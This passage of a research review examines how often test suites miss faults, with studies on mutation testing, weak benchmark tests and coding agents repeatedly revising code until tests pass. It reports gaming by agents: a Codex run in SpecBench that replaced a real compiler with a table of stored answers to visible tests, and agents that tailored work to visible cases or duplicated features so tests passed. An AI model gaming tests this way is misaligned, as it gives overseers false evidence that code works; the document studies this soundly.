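where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Drawing a tenth of the pool gives *p* = 0.91. Nearly every suite exposes the bug, so there is little difference left for the mutation score to explain. If the scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't be higher than

*r*max = φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

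where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a share *p* of its area. The limit is about 0.8 when *p* is one half, and 0.56 for the Closure bug. The usual rules of thumb would call that a moderate relationship even if it were as strong as it could possibly be. For another bug, 42% of the tests in the pool exposed it. Every suite drawn at the fixed sizes caught that bug, and the correlation came out as zero.

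This shows only that the low correlations don't prove mutation scores uninformative. To compare the measures fairly, Chen and colleagues built suites one test at a time from developers' tests for the 231 Java bugs. In one run they added a test only if it covered something new, and in another only if it caught a new mutant. Both kinds of suite exposed more bugs than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants until no test could add coverage, after which mutants worked better. The best approach was to use coverage first and then mutants. When the researchers discarded tests without reducing coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to expose the bug, but most suites that still caught all the same mutants kept it.

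They also replaced the all-or-nothing idea of coupling with a graded one, which they call probabilistic coupling. For a real fault *f* and a mutant *g*, it is

P(a test detects *f*, given that it detects *g*)

and a fault's overall figure is the highest value that any mutant achieves. Suppose the available tests for `smaller` use the pairs (2, 5), (5, 2), (−7, 3) and (3, −7), each with the right answer asserted. The absolute-value fault fails both tests that contain −7. The mutant that always returns `a` fails on (5, 2) and (3, −7), and one of those two tests also exposes the absolute-value fault, so the coupling is 0.5. It is 0.5 for the other two catchable mutants as well. A developer who picks one of these tests at random to catch a surviving mutant has an even chance of exposing the absolute-value fault too. Under the stricter definition the fault would simply count as uncoupled, since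 the strong suite catches all three mutants and misses it.

More recent work keeps the graded approach but has not settled the argument. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) defines a similar measure for neural networks, where a test catches a faulty model only with some probability. In August 2026, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* still described the mutation score as a contested proxy. It separates its absolute scores from experiments that change only the oracles and keep the mutants and suite size the same. The objection about size applies less to those experiments.

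Google uses mutants without relying on the mutation score. Its code base had about two billion lines by 2021, too many to run every test on every possible mutant. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a system that makes mutants only in the lines a programmer has just changed. According to *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the number of mutants, Google's tool makes at most one mutant per covered line and skips lines that developers have found uninteresting. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) explains that the programmer and the reviewer see any surviving mutants during code review. By then some projects had used the system for more than six years.

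Chen and colleagues note that this is close to what they recommend, which is to cover the code first and then use mutants to find what the tests don't check. It doesn't give a miss rate, because Google shows developers a selection of mutants and never tries to count them all. An evaluation covered almost 17 million mutants in 760,000 changes, and reviewers saw two million of the mutants. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* also warns that tests written just to catch certain mutants can do harm, because they may check how the code currently works instead of what the specification requires, and then fail whenever somebody makes a legitimate change.

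### What miss rate to expect

None of these studies measured the share of real mistakes that get past a good suite written by developers, which is the figure a team would most like to have. It can't be calculated from the collection of Java bugs, because the collection contains only mistakes that developers discovered after committing the code. Nobody recorded the mistakes that tests caught before then.

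The nearest substitute is how the complete developer-written suites did against mutants in the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes. Apache POI's suite missed 35% of them, JFreeChart's 21%, and those of Closure and Joda Time 11% each. The researchers assumed that all of these mutants were harmless, which they admit tends to be an overestimate, so the true miss rates are somewhat lower. (The fifth program, HSQLDB, is an odd case. Its suite executed only 27% of the statements but missed just 0.4% of the mutants, so almost all of the mutants must have been in code that the tests reached.)

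It seems reasonable to guess that a mature suite misses 10% to 30% of small accidental faults. The miss rate could be a few percent for gross errors in code with good unit tests. Automatically generated suites missed about 80% of bugs that developers had already let through, and the worst of the system-test suites failed to detect about 70% of cases where a whole method was missing. I expect real mistakes to be harder to catch than mutants on average, because many of the collected bugs needed a reworked algorithm, but no study here measured the difference.

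If 10 of 100 changes are faulty and the gate accepts all the others, a 10% miss rate leaves one faulty change among the 91 that pass, and an 80% miss rate leaves eight among 98. Either way, the evidence doesn't justify dismissing ordinary faults as a problem of a few percent and paying attention only to exploits.

All of these figures describe faults that arose without regard to the tests. A mutation tool edits the code mechanically, without reference to the assertions. The figures therefore provide little evidence about test fitting, where the agent consults the assertions as it writes the code.

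Take the strong suite for `smaller`, with its 100% coverage and its 100% mutation score. Both of its tests expect the answer 2, so this passes:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    return 2
```

A mutation tool would be unlikely to turn a correct function into one that always returns the single answer its tests expect. One more test with a different answer would rule that function out, and a suite that catches many mutants will usually contain such tests. But an agent that can read the new test can fit its code to that one too. Groce and colleagues gave a related warning that even if coverage normally goes along with good fault detection, it may not when people write tests to reach a required level of coverage, which they called "testing to the test". A mutation score likewise measures how a suite handles mutants, so it doesn't give the probability that the suite will reject code whose author has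 already adjusted it until every test passes.

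## How strong the tests that judge AI-written code are

Those estimates came mostly from ordinary project tests, which developers write to protect their own code against mistakes. Many of the test suites used to judge AI-written code are built to score models on benchmarks or to set rewards in training, so their builders have more reason to be thorough. The best of these suites seem very good. But the tests behind the best-known coding benchmark appear to pass about a third of the faulty patches that agents submit, even without any cheating, and the tests that agents write for themselves vary widely in quality.

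### Contest judges

Online judges are websites that set programming problems and run each submitted program on a hidden test suite. They accept a program if it passes every test, and many datasets for training code models treat accepted programs as correct. These suites ought to be among the strongest, because experts write them for exactly stated problems that mostly have one right output per input.

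In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the test suites of AtCoder, a programming contest site. They gave a coding agent a problem statement and one correct human solution, and asked it for up to 50 inputs that might break a wrong program. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the submitted programs being audited. The researchers then ran its inputs on 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted across 106 problems.

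A correct program can fail a test if the expected output is wrong or the input breaks the rules of the problem. The researchers therefore took the expected output from eight accepted human solutions and used slow brute-force programs to settle disagreements. A separate checker, which a language model wrote from the problem statement alone, had to confirm that each input was legal.

This caution was necessary. OpenAI's Codex, one of five agents in the study, found 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 of them (123 on a single problem) because a larger panel of 80 accepted programs supported the supposedly failing program's output, and another 15 because of rounding differences. That left 589 programs that AtCoder had accepted but that fail on a legal input.

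At least 2.9% of the accepted programs were faulty. The five agents together found faults in 906 programs, or 4.4%. Both figures are minimums, since a program can have a fault that none of the agents' inputs triggered. They are the share of accepted programs that were faulty, not the share of faulty programs that the tests missed. People wrote these programs, so the mistakes may differ from those AI agents make.

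The agents' test suites were no better overall than AtCoder's. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, each agent's suite came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests, but Codex's inputs missed 1,136 of these programs that the official tests caught. Even two strong suites for the same problem each miss faulty programs that the other catches.

### Benchmarks made from real bug fixes

By 2023, researchers had noticed that sparse tests made language models look better at coding than they were. That year, Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, about 80 times as many tests. It made new inputs by altering existing ones, for instance by removing or repeating an item in a list.

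That is much harder to do for SWE-bench, where an agent gets a real project and a description of a problem its users reported. A fix can touch several files, and a tool has to work out where a new test belongs before writing it. The project's developers wrote the official tests to confirm their own fix, as part of the same change, and had no need to tell good fixes from bad ones by other authors.

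In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran them on the developers' fixes and on agents' patches that had passed the official tests. When a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the official tests were too weak. One task was to make a plotting library handle missing data in its two inputs. The official test covered only gaps in both inputs at once, so it passed a patch that raised an error when just one input had gaps.

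New tests and a repaired program for reading test logs exposed 345 wrong patches that the December 2024 leaderboards had counted as passes, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the original tests were too weak to catch the errors. The log reader had also often misread other text as the name of a test, so some failures were never counted. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and the repaired log reader 79, with a small overlap. The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%). The scores changed little, with the leader on Verified falling from 55.0% to 53.6%.

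Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found far more. They first added tests for code near the fix that no test had reached. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and write new tests to reject them. One task in Django, a web framework, required a database password to be converted to text before use. The official test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

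The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, or one in five. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the miss rate. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the official tests. Adding the 2,184 faulty attempts that passed gives 6,143 faulty attempts, so the official tests missed 36% of them. The figure is 44% for the top-ranked agent, perhaps because a leaderboard rewards a wrong patch that passes as much as a correct one.

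That is worse than the 10% to 30% that seemed reasonable for small accidental faults in a mature project. But agents usually test a patch before they submit it, which removes many of the easy faults, so the ones that reach the official tests are harder to catch.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Stronger tests sometimes reject correct code, especially when a model could see the reference fix while writing them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, though others may remain. The new tests surely also miss some faults.

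Official tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions failed. If some of the 3,959 failures were correct, there were fewer faulty patches in total, and the official tests passed more than 36% of them.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken, for reasons that include overly strict tests and incomplete instructions. Human reviewers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and AI agents did so in 4.1%.

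By contrast, *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and a similar share of a sample from SWE-bench Pro. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automated filter had flagged. Gaps are probably also easier to find by trying to get a wrong patch past the tests than by reading them. OpenAI had 93 developers help screen the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but *UTBoost* still found 26 with inadequate tests.

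### What maintainers would merge

A patch can work and still be unfit to merge because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Comparisons between test results and human review therefore reflect these problems as well as weaknesses in the tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the largest comparison of test results with maintainers' judgement, found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers' approval rate for the AI patches was still 24 percentage points below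 the pass rate on the tests.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback.

For each rejection, maintainers said whether the patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Only the last reason is a matter of style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems.

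METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, separates the two kinds of problem more clearly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects without seeing the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests. None of the four was ready to merge, but only one had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable.

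The one-in-four figure comes from a tiny sample, but it is compatible with the one in five that SWE-ABS found. Before the adjustment for inconsistency, the maintainers in METR's larger study rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches. If a fifth of the passing patches were faulty, faults would explain roughly a third of the rejections, and quality or the maintainers' inconsistency would explain the rest. So the finding that half of the passing patches would not be merged does not mean that half of them don't work.

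### The suites that projects already have

In practice, most agents are judged by the tests of the project they are changing, and these can be much less thorough than a benchmark's tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents OpenHands and Aider, in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. They focused on code that handles a language model's output, for example by reading its reply and choosing which tool to run.

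On average, the projects' tests executed 44% of the lines in that code and caught 33.6% of the mutants. The share of mutants caught ranged from under 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code. Mutants in lines that no test runs count as missed. This code is awkward to test because a model can reply with almost anything and a test must first set up several connected parts of the system.

The gaps hid real bugs. The researchers built a test generator for this kind of code and found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the systems. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the paper.

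### Tests that agents write

An agent can fill such gaps by writing tests itself. On the 165 command-line programs of TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the planted faults and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. The other four agents each caught less than 40%.

The developer-written Java suites caught 65% to 89% of their mutants, but the comparison is unfair to the agents because Egashira and colleagues deliberately made their faults narrow. The typical program came with 679 reference tests, and for nearly three-quarters of the faults, only one of the program's tests detected the fault.

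The benchmark's specifications were far more detailed than normal documentation, which made its tasks easier. For 30 of the programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the developers' own documentation instead, and the model's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

Many of the misses came from tests that left out a combination of inputs. A search tool was supposed to accept several files, but the faulty version ignored the second one. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one file, so its test missed the fault. Other tests used the right input but checked the output too weakly. Claude Opus 5's test asked a program for a script for Elvish, a command-line shell, but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands. The faulty version passed even though it produced a script for a different shell.

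*SWE Atlas* uses a cruder fault that should be easier to catch. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) set agents 90 test-writing tasks in real projects, then replaced the code under test with a version that does nothing and ran the agents' tests again. In one task, the original function processes incoming mail and the replacement returns 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the program had already seen. Its test asserted that the result was 0, that a call counter stood at 0 and that two messages were still there, all of which are also true when the function does nothing.

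The reference tests used cases where the function has to change something, such as marking unread messages as read. The researchers found that weak assertions recurred among the failures of top models. The agents mostly tested what a function should do and seldom tested what it should leave unchanged.

Agents' tests can also reject correct code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these tests reject correct patches and how often they accept wrong ones, on 619 tasks that remained after removing the easiest. Each agent wrote tests for a reported problem, and the researchers ran those tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task.

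| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests missed about 11% of the wrong patches. That isn't directly comparable with the 36% for SWE-bench's official tests, because for the 11% figure, a patch counted as wrong only if it had failed the official tests. Patches with subtle faults that the official tests miss were counted as correct.

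A gate made of these tests would still be informative. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong patches, it would pass about 50 correct ones and at most 11 wrong ones, so fewer than one in five of the passing patches would be faulty, compared with half of the original 200. But it would also reject about 50 correct patches, and an agent that trusts its own tests would change that working code to satisfy them.

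In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for a web server that had failed to start when its settings listed several addresses. Its tests required an error when the list was empty. They did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests did. The problem report mentioned neither empty lists nor order, and anyone who writes tests for a vague request has to guess what it means.

### One agent, one misunderstanding

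Guessing is riskier when the same agent writes the code and the tests. A test can catch a fault only if the code's result differs from the one the test expects. A slip usually causes such a difference. For example, if the agent knows that `smaller` should return −7 for −7 and 3 but reverses the comparison by mistake, a test that expects −7 will fail.

If an agent misunderstands a requirement, the code and tests it writes can share the mistake, so the tests pass. Suppose a function should return the smaller of two numbers, and the agent takes "smaller" to mean "closer to zero". It writes code that compares absolute values and a test that expects 3 for −7 and 3. Mutation testing doesn't help. If a tool replaced the absolute values with the numbers themselves, the function would become correct, the test would fail, and the tool would count the failure as a caught fault.

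Suppose an author has a one in ten chance of misreading a request in this way. If one person writes the code and another independently writes the tests, both will misread the request about one time in a hundred. If a single agent writes both and keeps to its first reading, the wrong code will pass the wrong test one time in ten.

Having a different model write the tests should help, but models' mistakes are not fully independent. When Xie and colleagues had programs by several language models vote on the correct outputs for 1,795 contest inputs, a shared wrong answer beat the correct one in 15 cases. That is under 1%, on problems whose statements leave little room for misreading. On TestSuiteBench, the combined test suites of three models caught 59% of the planted faults, against 54% for the best suite alone. All three must have missed some of the rest simply because those faults are hard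 to trigger.

There is little direct evidence on how often an agent builds the same misreading into both its code and its tests. The rate probably depends a good deal on how detailed the request is. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their detailed specifications with the developers' documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests went wrong for lack of information three times as often. Many requests to coding agents are shorter than that documentation and leave more for the agent to guess.

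## What optimising for the tests does to the value of a pass

The miss rates so far are for faulty code tested once. But coding agents usually retry until the tests pass, often after reading the failure message. Retrying changes how much of the accepted code is faulty, even if the agent never cheats and the tests stay the same.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *m* the miss rate, and assume that correct code always passes. Out of all attempts, a share *q* is correct and passes, while a share (1 − *q*) × *m* is faulty and passes anyway. So among the attempts that pass,

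faulty share = (1 − *q*) × *m* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*)

If a strict suite has a miss rate of 5% and the agent gets the task right half the time, 4.8% of its passing code is faulty. With the same suite on a harder task that the agent gets right only 5% of the time, 48.7% of its passing code is faulty, so code that passes is only slightly more likely to be correct than faulty.

Independent retries don't change this share for any one task, because a passing attempt is equally likely to be faulty whether it was the first or the twentieth. Retries cause trouble on tasks the agent can't do, where *q* is zero and every pass is faulty. A single attempt at such a task passes 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

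Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks. Each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The tests miss 5% of faulty attempts, and the team accepts the first attempt that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 13% |
| 4 | 45 | 12 | 20% |
| 10 | 48 | 22 | 32% |
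| 20 | 48 | 34 | 42% |

The first few retries are worthwhile. After four attempts, the agent has finished nearly everything it can do, and almost all later passes come from the impossible tasks. If a faulty change does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is four attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They collected at least 200 solutions per model to each HumanEval problem, accepted the first that passed the original tests, and then checked it against the much larger EvalPlus suite. The share of accepted solutions that were faulty rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model, so the late passes came mainly from hard problems, where a pass was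 more likely to be wrong. When they weighted the harm of a faulty solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

### What feedback does to the miss rate

Independent retries don't change *m*, because the agent writes each new attempt without using the test results from the last one. An agent that reads a failure message edits its code to make that failure go away, and the edit may or may not remove the fault.

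Suppose the suite for `smaller` expects 2 for the pair 2 and 5, and −7 for the pair −7 and 3. The absolute-value version fails the second test by returning 3. The agent concludes that a negative first number needs special treatment:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < 0 or abs(a) < abs(b):
        return a
    return b
```

Both tests now pass, but the function still returns 3 when given 3 and −7. The agent fixed the failure it saw but misjudged the cause, with no intent to deceive. The suite caught the original fault but misses what remains, so its miss rate is higher for revised code than for first drafts.

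In the extreme case, the agent keeps editing until the tests pass, however long that takes. Every faulty final version then passes, so *m* is 100% and the formula reduces to 1 − *q*. The team learns nothing from the pass, because the tests would have passed whether or not the code was faulty.

The code may still be good, because feedback also helps the agent find real faults, which raises *q*. If feedback raises *q* from 50% to 80% and *m* from 5% to 15%, the faulty share of passing code falls from 4.8% to 3.6%. If *q* rises only to 60%, with the same rise in *m*, the faulty share increases to 9.1%.

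*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence for the rise in *q*. The researchers set language models 31 security-sensitive programming tasks, each with visible tests and hidden tests that checked different behaviours. To isolate the effect of feedback, they had the models revise copies of the same first drafts, at most twice. Feedback that put security failures first turned 80 failing drafts into code that passed the hidden tests and broke no working drafts. Raw failure logs led to 83 repairs and broke three working drafts.

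But feedback did not help fix faults that the visible tests missed. On one of the three benchmarks, only 21 of 110 first drafts failed a visible test, and revision repaired four of those 21. A draft that passed the visible tests got no feedback, even if a hidden attack would have succeeded against it.

The results look worse with longer revision on bigger projects. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) gave 449 bug reports to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One program used the model to write a fix, and another used it to write a test from the same report. In 229 cases the first fix passed the test, but 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For the other 220, the model could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. After revision, 22 fixes passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 fixes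 that passed after revision failed the benchmark's tests.

One Django task concerned a field that stores JSON data. The revised code displayed ordinary values correctly and passed the generated test. When it couldn't convert a value to JSON, it displayed an empty placeholder instead of the value itself, which the hidden test required.

The jump from 22% to 64% doesn't show that feedback caused the extra faults. The first attempt had failed on all 220 tasks, so they were probably harder, and the formula predicts a higher faulty share for harder tasks at any miss rate. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test and telling the model only whether its fix had passed. This should have helped a lot if fitting to the visible test were the main problem, but eight of 14 passing fixes were still wrong with Claude, and 11 of 16 with GPT-4o. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that much of the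 jump came from harder tasks.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem years before coding agents existed. Their programs repeatedly edited faulty code and ran the tests until an edit passed. GenProg, the best known, made random patches by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It kept the patches that passed the most tests, combined and altered them, and repeated the process.

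GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the 55. For 37, no reported patch even produced the right output on the test inputs. Some tests had checked only that the program exited without signalling an error.

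Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Deleting code is an easy way to make a failing test pass when no other test checks what that code did. Some deletions removed safety checks and opened security holes. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and its patches for three of the 27 were correct.

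They then added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again on those bugs, and it produced no patches. In the formula, the stronger tests had lowered *m*, but *q* was still close to zero, so there were no correct patches to pass.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard counted the patches that two later systems could generate for 69 of the same bugs. For 45 of the bugs, neither system could generate a correct patch, however long it searched. For most of the others, there was only one correct patch, typically among hundreds of wrong ones that also passed the tests. The exception was PHP, whose suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's. For PHP bugs, typically only tens of wrong patches passed for each correct one.

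When the systems could make more kinds of edit, they were capable of producing correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer of them. The extra edits also produced more wrong patches that passed the tests, and the search could stop at one of those before it reached a correct one. Information from outside the tests did help. Prophet, one of the systems, had learned from successful human patches which edits were likely to be right, and it tried those first. Its first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 69 bugs, while GenProg had correctly patched only one.

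In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used held-out tests to measure how much less a pass means when a tool optimises for it. They took 998 faulty student programs from six short C assignments, such as finding the smallest of four numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and the other mostly generated by a tool to cover every branch of a model solution. When GenProg repaired programs using the instructor's tests, its median patch passed all of those tests but only 75% of the other suite. This is overfitting, a term from machine learning for a model that does well on its training examples and worse on new ones.

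Patches overfitted less when the test suite guiding the search was more complete, and more when the search used generated tests instead of the instructor's. Repair was riskiest for programs that were already nearly right, where the tools were as likely to make held-out tests fail as to make them pass. The students also overfitted, although they saw only how many tests they had passed. The tools did no worse than the students.

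Overfitting remained common in later repair tools. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study by Le and colleagues in which 73% to 81% of patches on two sets of C programs were overfitted. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the same term for agents' patches on SWE-bench, where SWE-ABS found that about one passing patch in five was wrong. The benchmarks differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a lower rate from language models because they have learned from a great deal of human code and so start with a much higher *q* than a program making random edits.

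### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench, released in May 2026, to measure the problem on whole programs. Each of its 30 tasks gives an agent a written specification, skeleton code and a visible test suite. The smallest task is a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000 lines.

The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test runs one query that does all three. The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests, and the reference solution passes them all. The main measure is

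gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

The largest gaps were on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The researchers attribute this to possible interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the tests of single features. The trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21 (a perfect fit would be 1). Some of the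 gaps also rest on very few tests. One database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

The researchers also varied how the agents searched for a solution. AIDE keeps a branching tree of versions and develops the most promising. Linear revises a single version repeatedly and submits the last one. Autoresearch does the same but submits whichever version had the best visible score. No method was best for every agent. AIDE gave Codex its highest held-out score but gave OpenCode its largest gap, and Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three.

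Longer search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, and the largest gaps often widened too. The gap can grow even when the program improves. If the visible score rises from 50% to 95% and the held-out score rises from 45% to 60%, the gap grows from 5 points to 35.

In one run, though, the search made the result worse. Codex had written a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

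An earlier study by the same group followed agents for 100 steps as they tried to speed up code for graphics chips. The code ran faster in isolation more often than it sped up the full training of a model, and this gap grew from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred. Exploits explain only part of the gap, because code can be truly faster and still make no difference to a large job in which it plays a small part.

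### What a gap shows

Honest mistakes can also produce a gap between the two suites' pass rates, because the held-out tests are harder. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as gaming, on the grounds that a program that met the specification would pass both suites. But suppose each feature of a program has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The program will pass about 95% of tests that need one feature and 77% (0.95⁵) of tests that need five. This 18-point gap would appear even if the agent had never seen a test.

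Some of the SpecBench results support this. Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do that work when the visible tests covered it. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. SpecBench suggests that some combinations are hard to build.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision and that nobody had optimised for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as ones that called a function with too many arguments. The compiler's developers had relied on a suite of over 900 valid programs, so none of their tests checked whether it rejected invalid ones. This looks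 more like an untested requirement than reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues count it as reward hacking.

To find out how much of a gap comes from optimisation, researchers need to compare agents that can run the tests with agents that can't. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) made this comparison in a small study at Microsoft. In 18 runs, GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another. The researchers' 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

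In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the suite and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The 11 agents that used the suite each passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those 11 runs, the demonstration page had its own copy of at least one major feature, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one of the seven, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another run had no library, just a single file of 1,758 lines.

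Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were accurate and the agents satisfied them. Access to the tests also helped a lot, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced a working library that passed all 222 tests in four of its six runs with access, and never passed more than 189 without it. Optimising for the tests improved what they measured, but in most of the runs that used the tests it also damaged something they didn't measure. These proportions come from only a few runs of two agents on one task, so they could easily differ elsewhere.

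Another way to identify fitting is to read the agent's code and the record of its work. *AgentSWE* (2026) did this for coding agents that were building or improving other AI agents. It found that the coding agents had tailored their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs on one kind of task and in 13 of 33 on another. One delivery scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the held-out ones.

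SpecBench therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. An agent can pass nearly every visible test with software that fails when its features are used together in ordinary ways. The worst cases are on large programs, and more search doesn't reliably fix them. The size of the gap doesn't measure how often agents game tests, or how much smaller the gap would have been if the agents had never seen the visible tests. SpecBench also provides little evidence about the Qwen Team's prediction that gates lose value as training continues, because its agents searched for solutions using models that were already trained.

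### Why stronger models have smaller gaps

On SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have smaller gaps. Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of held-out tests that a program failed. The trend therefore shows mainly that stronger models write better software, rather than that they are less inclined to game the tests. It also has exceptions, since Claude Code had gaps of more than 40 points with Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model.

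The formula predicts this trend even if every model is equally honest. With a miss rate of 20%, the faulty share is 17% for an agent that gets half of its attempts right and 2% for one that gets 90% right. Stroebl and colleagues found the same relationship in several model families. When a model was less accurate on a single attempt, a larger share of its passing solutions were wrong, mostly on problems with poor tests.

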